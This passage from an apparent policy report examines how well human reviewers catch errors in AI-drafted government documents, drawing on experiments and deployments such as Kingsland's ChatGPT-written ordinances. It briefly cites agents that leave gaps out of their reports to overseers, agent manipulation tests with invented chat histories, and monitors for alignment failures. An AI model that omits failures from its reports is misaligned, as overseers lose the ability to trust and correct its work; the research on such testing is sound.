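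Organisations can find some weaknesses through testing without publishing them. NatWest's testers tried to manipulate its agent with invented chat histories and computer code, and the bank then replayed the attacks to confirm that its changes worked. This protects only against attacks the testers thought of.

### Designs that combine triggers

An office that combines triggers will miss fewer cases, but the false alarms from each trigger add up. *CivicShield* (2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots that would wrongly refuse about 7.8% of legitimate queries. This figure is an estimate, not a measurement from a working chatbot, and the paper calls the rate unacceptable for public services. Its proposed remedy is to let a single alarm raise a risk score without refusing the query, and to redirect some people instead of turning them away.

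*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added novelty detectors to a model that checks content for harmful behaviour. With false alarms held at 2%, the checker alone found 44.1% of failures. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 56.3%, but adding perplexity as well reduced it to 50.2%. Several checkers of the same kind found 42.5%, slightly fewer than one checker alone. An office therefore gains more from adding a signal that fails in different cases than from adding another copy of the same checker, and it has to test each addition.

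Airbnb's system is the most developed combination of methods in live use. It applies fixed rules to sensitive topics, uses a model to decide other cases, and gives users the right to ask for a person. Its trial did not measure missed cases.

Other designs have less evidence behind them. In *Think Before You Act*, an agent consults four layers of rules before it acts, from general principles to the particular situation, and decides for itself whether to escalate. The paper supports this design with case studies. It acknowledges that the agent may give different answers to the same question and that manipulative wording can lead it to break its rules, weaknesses that a fixed rule outside the agent does not have.

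*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software check each action by an AI agent against the law in force at that moment. This would address changes in the law directly, if someone kept the software's machine-readable rules up to date. The paper leaves testing an open question.

In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) describe the system closest to what a benefits office needs, although their example is medication instructions for patients. The system requires human review if a text is hard to read, departs from its source, contains a safety-critical passage or shows high uncertainty. It also compares doses in the text with structured medical data. They have built the system but not yet tested whether its alarms match human judgement, so an office that copied it would have to find its own thresholds.

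## Controlled experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

The calculations for the imaginary council assumed that officers catch 60% of the errors in the letters they review. Experiments can measure the share of errors that reviewers actually catch, because the researchers know in advance which advice or drafts are wrong. In experiments that measured this, reviewers caught anywhere from about a quarter of the errors to nearly all of them. Many experiments measure only how often people follow a machine's advice, not how often they catch its errors.

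### Officials and professionals who receive machine advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on automation bias and selective adherence. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't.

In the first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

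The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither tendency. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These results offer limited reassurance because they compare how much people defer to an algorithm and to an expert. If officials accept advice from both too readily, the comparison shows no difference. Participants also had the contradicting evidence in front of them, whereas a benefits officer has to open the payslip to find it.

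Dutch police officers who used a mock predictive policing system followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition, according to *‘Just like I thought’*. Officials who behave this way will catch errors that look wrong to them. An official would probably question a letter that wrongly gives a pensioner a weekly income of £1,300, but not one that wrongly gives £325 for a tenant with a steady job.

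*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment with 1,411 professionals outside government, who worked in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed. One group decided without AI recommendations. A second group saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

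The professionals followed both models equally often. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The biased advice still changed decisions. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

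The professionals in this study rejected nearly half of the model's advice, but they rejected good and bad advice alike, so a high rejection rate does not show that oversight is working. The EU Policy Lab (2025), in the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

People followed biased advice more closely in a University of Washington experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials but names and affiliations that signalled different races. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI suggestions. People followed the biased system to different degrees in the two studies, but the bias affected the final decision in both.

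### How many errors reviewers catch in text and case files

The closest tested equivalent to the council's letters is a doctor's AI-drafted reply to a patient, since in both cases a professional reads and edits a generated draft, then sends it to someone who will rely on it. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians dealt with the errors inadequately, which is a catch rate of 25–35%.

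With a catch rate of 30%, the council's officers would correct 84 of the 280 faulty letters in their referred queue instead of 168. Review for a £400 error would be worthwhile only if the chance of an error were above 5%, twice the earlier threshold. About one in five drafts was faulty in both settings. But the catch rate is only a rough estimate, because it is based on four errors and 20 physicians from one hospital system.

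Reviewers did much better in a trial at Stanford. In the United States, a court can give a default judgment against someone who never responds to a claim, but staff are supposed to check first that the claim meets legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) recruited 66 law students to check debt-collection files from Los Angeles, which averaged about 55 pages. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. In half of the reviews, students had help from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. It assessed whether each requirement was satisfied and quoted the passages it relied on, with links to the original pages.

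| Requirement the file failed | Reviews with this defect (of 204 per group) | Found without the assistant | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's last known address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% |

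Across all five rows, students found 75% of defects without the assistant and 84% with it. Most of the gain came from one requirement, and several of the other differences amount to only one or two reviews. Average accuracy across all requirements rose by 5.3 percentage points, and reviewing each requirement took about a quarter less time.

These are defects in the court files, so the table does not show how often students caught the assistant's own mistakes. In a separate analysis, Worledge and colleagues found that students corrected most of those mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. Students with the assistant were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of seven requirements, and two points less accurate on the seventh. The advantage was not statistically significant, so the trial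 gives weaker evidence that students improved on the assistant's accuracy than that the assistant helped them.

Students also raised many false alarms. Unaided students wrongly rejected 18% of the files that had no defect serious enough to block judgment, and students with the assistant wrongly rejected 9%. The council's calculations assumed that officers spoil only 1% of correct letters. If they spoiled 9%, at a cost of £400 each, review would do more good than harm only when the chance of an error was above about 15%, instead of 4.1%. A benefits officer's false alarm may cost less than £400, because it may only delay a correct letter while someone checks it again.

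The law students may have done so much better than the physicians for two reasons. They had to answer a specific question about each requirement, with the evidence in front of them, while the physicians had to decide whether a plausible reply was good enough to send. The students were also looking for defects, whereas a physician clearing an inbox is trying to get through the messages. The subject matter and participants also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the checklist.

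A reviewer who already knows what the text should contain can do better still. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review of speech-recognition notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what was said. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

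Other studies of public servants measure the finished work rather than how many errors staff catch. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a field experiment, found that generative AI improved quality and speed when staff looked for information in complex documents. An office could see such gains even if its staff passed on most of the model's errors.

### Rare errors, time and volume

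Errors were far more common in these experiments than in a working office. Naito argues that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. In a well-known 2005 visual search experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

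The court trial showed a similar pattern. Students found 91% of the instances of the most common defect and 50% of the instances of the rarest. But the rarest defect occurred only six times, and tracing who owned a debt takes more reasoning than finding a date.

On the council's figures, reading every letter would correct fewer letters than reading just those a trigger refers only if the catch rate fell from 60% to below 42%. In the search experiment, the catch rate fell by about a quarter, from 93% to 70%, but error rates differed much more there than they do between referred letters and all letters. The same proportional fall would take the council's officers to about 45%. The rarity of errors alone would therefore probably not make reading everything the worse choice; fatigue or lack of time would also have to lower the catch rate.

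The evidence on review time is less direct. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each file, less than half of what the students had. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have blocked judgment, and the court had rejected none of them. Unaided students found 8 of the 11 such defects in their reviews. However, the court's staff also lacked the students' explicit checklist, which may raise accuracy, and nobody assigned the time limits at random, so the comparison does not show what an extra six minutes would achieve.

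The trial also does not show how volume affects a reviewer, because each student read the same number of files in one session. The patent examiners described earlier search less once a promotion reduces their time for each application. They are better evidence on this point because they do the job for a living and their employer made the change.

### Whether the reviewer sees the machine's answer first

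The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes similar, older results. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. The crews also cross-checked less when the automation was present.

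Referring uncertain cases to a person may do little to prevent errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind an office would send to a person. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped them when the model was right. When it was wrong, the answers gave no meaningful benefit, and people adopted an incorrect answer more often than not. Low confidence had picked out suitable cases for review, but showing the model's answers undid much of the benefit of asking a person.

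The same study also had people answer smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. Their accuracy then no longer depended in the same way on whether the model was right. For the council, this would mean asking an officer to work out the claimant's weekly income from her payslip before seeing the draft. The officer would get £300, and the software could compare that with the draft's £325.

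This resembles cognitive forcing, in which a design makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them commit to an answer first. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) lists such designs among the remedies for overreliance and cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Participants in that experiment relied less on wrong advice with cognitive forcing than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An office that adopted such a design would need to keep its staff from bypassing it on busy days.

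### Explanations, citations and displayed confidence

Ordinary explanations have a poor record. They had no effect on trust among the Dutch police officers. Gaudeul and colleagues showed professionals how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but this did not help them follow the fair model more than the biased one. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their own experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice.

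Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which free-text explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations. A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and Naito notes that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to read.

Explanations that help a reviewer check the answer are more promising. The court assistant copied its quotations directly from the file and highlighted them on the original page. Most of the time savings came on requirements where students would otherwise have searched through many pages. However, the trial had no group that used the assistant without citations, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from them. A citation also leads the reviewer only to evidence the model used. It would take the council's officer straight to the payslip but would not reveal a hospital letter that the model had ignored.

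There is less evidence for showing users how confident the AI is. The EDPS suggests doing this, but the mammogram experiment it cites did not test the idea. Models often assign high confidence to the errors they repeat, so a score beside the £325 figure could reassure the officer about the letter that needs checking.

### Accountability, warnings and training

Organisations often respond to weak review by reminding staff that they are responsible for the decision. In an experiment on shortlisting job applicants, a warning that the system could make errors led people to check its recommendations more thoroughly, but a reminder of their responsibility did not. Financial incentives were no more effective than the reminder in the Joint Research Centre's study, where professionals ignored advice that would have earned them more money.

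Warnings also have limits. Gaudeul and colleagues told the professionals who used the generic model that it took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they still followed it as often as others followed the fair model. A general warning that errors exist seems to encourage checking when there is something to check, as in a job application. It helps less when nobody can tell from a single case whether the advice is biased.

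In the University of Washington experiment, taking a test of unconscious bias before the task reportedly reduced bias by 13%. Most of the bias remained, and the effect may not last beyond a single session.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases with known errors. This is plausible, since professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. In the court trial, both groups had the same 80 minutes of training, which included practice on acceptable and unacceptable cases. The good results are encouraging for an office that trains its staff this way, but the trial did not measure how much the training contributed.

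### Telling a reviewer why a case was referred

A council could show an officer the referred draft alone or with a note such as "This letter contains a new address." The note would save time and direct attention to a real risk, but it might also lead the officer to confirm the address and sign the letter without checking the income figure.

Experiments on human reviewers have so far provided more evidence about warnings and explanations than about notes of this kind. The Joint Research Centre's results with a warning suggest that giving reviewers a reason may change little if it does not tell them what to examine. However, Green (2021) cites evidence that people give too much weight to whatever an algorithm highlights.

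*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI agents that grade other systems' work and can inspect the evidence themselves. A false claim from an earlier screening could still change their verdicts. Telling the agents to ignore all earlier information suppressed this effect but also removed some helpful corrections. Human reviewers may behave differently, but the council would face the same trade-off between keeping useful hints and blocking misleading ones.

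German tax offices in effect accept this narrowing, since officials handling a flagged return deal only with the flagged points. For generated letters, it would be safer to require the same few checks on every referred draft, including the income calculation, and to show the officer the reason for referral only after those checks are done. Officers would lose some of the time that a note giving the reason saves them.

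The council could test this by giving half its officers the reason and the other half no reason. Each letter would contain two known errors, and the reason would mention only one of them. If the officers given the reason found more of the mentioned errors and fewer of the others than the second group did, the reason would be narrowing their attention.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

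Ben Green, of the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they cannot. People struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's output, explanations do not reliably help them, and their overrides are often mistaken.

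The second step in the argument is that if a government treats a human reviewer as an adequate safeguard, an agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm without dealing with its flaws. Oversight then gives the public "a false sense of security" and lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility for harm to the official who signed. Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if that process approved it.

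The experiments only partly support the claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms. Physicians missed most errors in drafted replies, radiologists followed wrong suggestions, and professionals failed to distinguish a biased model from a fair one. But law students found three-quarters of the defects in long files without help, and corrected most of an assistant's mistakes.

The strength of Green's argument depends largely on whether the reviewer can find out the right answer. Many government algorithms of the kind Green examined predict something, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, that a reviewer can't check against any document in the file. A reviewer can check a claimant's earnings against a payslip, so the argument is weaker for the amounts and dates in a generated letter. It is stronger for a sentence stating that a tenant had no good reason for claiming late.

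The second step does not follow from catch rates, and none of these experiments tested it. A test would have to examine whether agencies adopt worse systems when they can promise a reviewer. They have an incentive to do so in American federal hiring, where an official's independent review can remove a system's testing requirements. If that official catches few errors, applicants lose the protection of testing and gain little from the review.

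One reply, the article in The Parliament Magazine, accepts much of the evidence but not the conclusion. It points out that child welfare experts have corrected erroneous algorithmic advice and that drivers have intervened when their autonomous cars were in danger. It calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. This is close to the first stage of Green's proposal, because an agency that ran a trial like the one at Stanford on its own letters would have the evidence Green asks for. The remaining disagreement is about the period before the trial, when Green would not let the agency rely on the reviewer.

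*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) replies that better institutional design can force officials to use their judgement. It suggests randomly auditing their responses, with attention to officials who approve cases faster than anyone could check them or who never override the system. Such monitoring can reveal officials who do not read the files. It would have done little about the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study, who constantly overrode the models for poor reasons, unless the auditors knew which overrides were correct.

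One could also reply that unaided officials make mistakes too. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments granted by the Los Angeles court and found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award. If a flawed model and a mediocre reviewer together made fewer errors, refusing to use them would leave more people with wrong judgments. This is a good argument for comparing the whole process with the one it replaces, but it does not answer Green's point about responsibility, because a person with a wrong judgment still needs someone other than the last clerk to answer for it.

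The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green describing human overseers as "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A government could change those conditions by hiring more staff or referring fewer cases. But if a rule requires a reviewer and leaves the schedule unchanged, Green's prediction is reasonable.

### What short experiments miss about long-serving officials

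Some features of these experiments probably make reviewers look better than they would be at work. Participants know that researchers are watching them, and they encounter errors often. They have no backlog and review only twelve files. A single session also cannot reproduce the experience of an officer who has read several hundred correct drafts in a row and learned that checking rarely finds anything.

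In other ways, real reviewers may be better placed to catch errors than the participants in these experiments. The law students were new to debt-collection cases, while court staff often have months of experience with hundreds of files and get feedback from judges. An experienced benefits officer may know that a certain employer pays every four weeks, or may phone a landlord to check a detail. Worledge and colleagues call for a more realistic evaluation for this reason. The mammogram study suggests that experience does not remove automation bias, but reading an image in a test differs from handling a claim while speaking to someone by phone.

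Officials' behaviour may also change with events. The Dutch civil servants were tested just after a national scandal about discrimination and showed no selective adherence. The same test five years later might give a different result.

Finally, participants in these experiments face no consequences for disagreeing with the software. Law students who ticked "not satisfied", for example, did not have to write a report. By contrast, the EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that recommends decisions on benefit eligibility and leaves the final decision to a caseworker. A member of a civil-society organisation suggested that caseworkers short of time might be under pressure not to disagree with Avola, because they might have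 to write a report to justify their disagreement, which quality-assurance staff would then check.

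## Records and staff accounts from government deployments

In a working office, nobody knows in advance which drafts are wrong, so no one can calculate a catch rate the way the researchers did in their experiments. The evidence is chat logs, final documents and what staff tell reporters. A log can show how much an official changed a draft, and a mistake found later in the final document shows that the review missed it.

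### Ordinances in Kingsland, Georgia

An unusually detailed record comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people. The reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments for chatbot sessions that officials had used in writing laws. Some refused, many are still searching, and a handful sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, handed over all 1,974 sessions from a free ChatGPT account, covering November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh describes the sessions in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

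On 23 December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT a set of data-centre regulations proposed in another Georgia county and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the ordinance, including its standards for water and noise. Before the council voted on 9 March 2026, one member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had done it. The council adopted the ordinance by three votes to none.

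The ordinance restricted large data centres to light and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). The city also held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one. Anyone who compared the ordinance with the city's code could have found the missing district, and the city had almost eleven weeks to check between the first draft and the vote.

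Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper. By then a businessman had asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park open to data centres. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reports that city staff reviewed the ordinance and decided it needed more work, and that Spell apologised in a public notice. The council later rescinded the ordinance. A hearing would have given residents a chance to raise problems before the vote.

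A second ordinance concerned devices that stop contaminated water from flowing back into the public supply. ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a fee resolution and a staff guide, and Spell answered "yes" each time. The city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. Kingsland's water superintendent told Hsieh that the package's $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the superintendent did not recognise another of the fees. A case-level trigger could have helped, because software can easily detect a new fee in a draft and send it to the department concerned.

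Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance receives human review, and that the city will use ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that some sessions lasted only three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. An anti-discrimination policy came from a single prompt, and the city passed it four days later with only the contact details changed.

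The short sessions do not disprove Spell's account, because the log records only time spent in the chat and Spell could have read the text afterwards. A careful reviewer would also leave a good draft unchanged. The errors are stronger evidence against the account, because the review, whatever it involved, missed a district that does not exist and a fee that residents would have paid every year instead of once. But these are individual mistakes that a reporter found, and nobody has checked every ordinance to count the errors ChatGPT made or the ones Spell removed.

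The council members were also reviewers, but nobody told them before they voted that ChatGPT had written the text. This may have mattered, because a warning about possible errors can make people check more thoroughly.

The AI Governance Institute recommends that a reviewer record at least one edit, comment or sign-off before an organisation approves an AI-drafted document. Kingsland's anti-discrimination policy could have passed that test, because somebody had changed the contact details. Reviewers would leave a more useful record if they noted what they checked the text against, such as the zoning code or the current fee list.

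### Errors that staff corrected in two Washington cities

Logs from Washington State give a better impression of review. Two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT conversations and obtained thousands of pages. They concentrated on Bellingham and Everett, which replied fastest and most fully. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, gives several examples of errors that ChatGPT made and staff noticed:

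- invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport, in an update to the city's long-term plan;
- a state law that does not exist, in a social media policy for a police analyst;
- a reference to a non-existent document, in advice on whether Everett should keep a pollution liability on its books;
- wrong percentages for how many residents in each racial group struggled with housing costs;
- a summary of 29 public comments that reported concern about rapid development, when the employee who read them found mostly support for more housing.

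RANGE Media's *Washington cities’ AI policies play catch-up as officials embrace new tech*, the second article in the series, concludes that staff corrected most of the errors in drafts of official documents. Everett's council later approved a plan containing long passages from ChatGPT, and the published version does not appear to contain factual mistakes. Mayor Cassie Franklin was not worried, because so many people oversee the document.

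The logs probably make review look somewhat better than it was. An employee who notices an error often complains to the chatbot, and the logs record the complaint. The reporters could find errors that nobody noticed only by checking the final documents.

Staff edited AI-drafted letters much less than AI-drafted plans. When a Bellingham resident, Bre Garcia, complained that the city had not ploughed her street, an official had ChatGPT write the reply and added four words. An Everett employee used ChatGPT to generate more than 20 letters supporting the city's application for $7 million in housing funds, for outside organisations and politicians to sign. The final application contained 23 support letters, almost all identical to ChatGPT's versions. Franklin sent a member of Congress a letter generated entirely from a three-sentence prompt, and could not remember whether staff had disclosed this.

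A polite letter contains few facts, so a reviewer may have little to correct. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, describes reading AI drafts "top to bottom" and changing perhaps a word or two. If that is accurate, a log of Lund's letters would look much the same as a log of letters that nobody had read. But the reply to Garcia made an important factual claim, that crews had made multiple trips to her street. An official would have needed the ploughing records to verify it.

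Following Washington's guidelines for state employees would have produced a better record. The guidelines call for labels on AI-generated content that give the model, the exact prompt and the reviewer's name. None of the records Sanford reviewed disclosed that staff had used AI. Some conversations are missing from the records. Lund had used chatbots without logging in, so the software did not save the chats, and Lund considered the work "transitory" under the state's records law.

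### AI in federal rulemaking

Several U.S. federal agencies now use or test AI in writing regulations. In January 2026, ProPublica used Department of Transportation records and interviews with six staff members to report on the department's plan to draft rules with Google's Gemini. "We want good enough," the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, according to meeting notes. He told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days. Writing and revising a complex rule can take months or years.

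More than 100 employees attended a demonstration of Gemini in December 2025. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work and staff would do the rest. The sample document appeared to lack the text of the regulation itself. Three people present said the presenter showed little concern about false statements, because staff would deal with them. One employee concluded that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product".

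Proofreading is a weak check on a safety rule. Anyone would notice if the regulation itself were missing, but only someone who knew the existing law and the industry would notice a missing exception for one type of gas pipeline. Staff who write a rule themselves have to study the law and the industry, but a proofreader can finish without doing so.

The interviews describe a plan and employees' fears about it, so they don't show how well staff check real drafts. By January the department had used AI on one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. The department claimed to be leading a wider federal effort, but one senior technology official in the administration dismissed that claim as marketing. However, the Treasury has also reported a tool that can draft regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

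Agencies generally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it, so outsiders can find mistakes. Software may now process those comments before officials read them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Everett employee caught ChatGPT's misreading because there were only 29 comments to read. An agency with thousands would have to compare the summary with a random sample of the originals. Otherwise, officials might see an objection that should have triggered human review only in the model's paraphrase.

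Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports that in 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office, had ChatGPT judge whether humanities grants counted as diversity programmes and limited each answer to fewer than 120 characters. An answer that short has no room for evidence from the application, so a reviewer would have to reassess the grant from the full file. The practice came to light through a lawsuit over cancelled grants.

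Another lawsuit exposed an error that was easier to detect. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge blocked changes to grants for preventing teenage pregnancy because the health department had relied on nonexistent studies, apparently invented by AI. The changes were to grant policy, not a formal regulation. Any official who looked up the studies would have found the problem. Software could also have referred the draft for human review by searching for each reference and flagging those it could not find.

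Litigation can expose such failures only if somebody suspects them. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, so people who want to challenge that use cannot tell which rules to challenge (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026).

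Future investigators may also have fewer logs. In August 2026, the National Archives advised agencies that AI used for "personal convenience" falls outside record-keeping rules (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). If an official treated a first draft as a personal convenience, nobody could later compare it with the published text the way Hsieh did in Kingsland.

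### Whether staff have time to check

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable" when talking about AI agents in IT work. According to Will's account of the conference, the proposal would give agents minimal privileges and let them run without a person only where an agency had analysed its networks, isolated the risky parts and had a good framework for managing risk. Staff would monitor the tools continuously instead of approving each step.

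This is a reasonable exchange for some IT tasks, since an official doesn't need to stop an agent from deleting a file if it can't delete one. It suits benefit letters less well, because the harm comes from a wrong statement in a letter the software is supposed to send, and limiting the agent's permissions would not prevent that. Rojas also expects agents to do the work "and then report back to us". Smyth and colleagues found that agents often leave gaps in their work out of such reports, so the department would need to monitor system logs as well.

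Ajay Phogat, the Customs and Border Protection adviser who disagreed, emphasised security threats and responsibility. Phogat compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands it over remains responsible for the consequences. This is a reason for an agency to want a person involved, but it does not rebut Rojas's point that the department cannot supply one. Other speakers took positions in between. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, allows only specific models and monitors them continuously.

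Staff cuts can also remove the people best able to check AI output. The Department of Transportation had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, in the year before ProPublica's report. A speaker at an event covered by Government Executive (2025) described an "exodus" of people from government just when agencies needed staff who understood AI. Everett's mayor said the city's communications team lost staff and was then among the first to adopt AI. If that pattern is common, staff will have the least time to review text in the offices that generate the most of it.

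Surveys of public servants provide more information about how much they use AI than about whether they check its output. More than 40% of American public-sector employees used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024, according to Gallup figures that Transformer cites. In a survey of 300 state and local IT directors cited by RANGE Media, nearly 80% were concerned about a lack of clear regulations on AI. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that some employees use AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions, but she did not say how many.

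Estimates of time saved have a similar gap. A State Department official said the department's chatbot saved each person about two hours a week on average. The estimate, as reported, does not separate time saved on drafting from time added by checking, and an agency needs to know the checking time to calculate how many reviewers it requires. If an employee saves two hours by not verifying anything, the work shifts to whoever finds the mistakes, and the agency is no more efficient.

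### How rarely Polish counsellors changed a profile

Older scoring systems have a longer record than generative AI. They produced categories or recommendations instead of text, so officials' disagreements with them are easier to count.

From 2014, Polish job centres used software that scored unemployed people on 24 items and assigned each person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Counsellors could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the system, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Accounts of the system gave reasons including lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019.

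These reasons suggest that many counsellors were not exercising independent judgement, but the percentage alone cannot establish that. Counsellors could have corrected nearly all the errors if the software put 0.6% of people in the wrong profile, but at most about one error in nine if it put 5% in the wrong profile. Finding out which explanation is right would require an independent assessment of which profiles were wrong. The safeguard in the Austrian job-service ruling, where managers monitored how often advisers changed the system's results, has the same limit.

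### The Home Office's extra step for disagreement

The design of the software can lower the override rate too. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends action on people who may face removal from the country. In November 2024, the Guardian reported on training manuals and other documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International. An official who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons, while an official who accepted it only had to click a button and confirm that other systems were up to date. The Home Office described the tool as rules-based and said that a person remained responsible for each decision.

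The Home Office has a good reason to ask officials to explain why they reject a recommendation, because their explanations can reveal faults in the tool. But the extra work gives a busy official a reason to accept a doubtful recommendation. People feared this pressure with Avola, the Dutch benefits tool, and in the Home Office it was built into the screen that officials used.

An office could remove the imbalance by also requiring a reason for acceptance. Singapore's framework suggests a written justification before approval only for high-risk actions, and the time required explains the limit. If officers at the imaginary council took three minutes to explain each decision on their 1,500 referred letters, they would spend 75 hours writing, half of their review time for the year. A quicker rule would have the officer enter one fact from the source, such as the monthly pay on the payslip, whether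 or not they agreed with the draft. This would take seconds and require the officer to open the document.

### What a low override rate can mean

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change or reject. In the notation of the referral formula, it adds the errors that reviewers catch (p × d) to the correct outputs that they spoil, (1 − p) × s:

Override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × s

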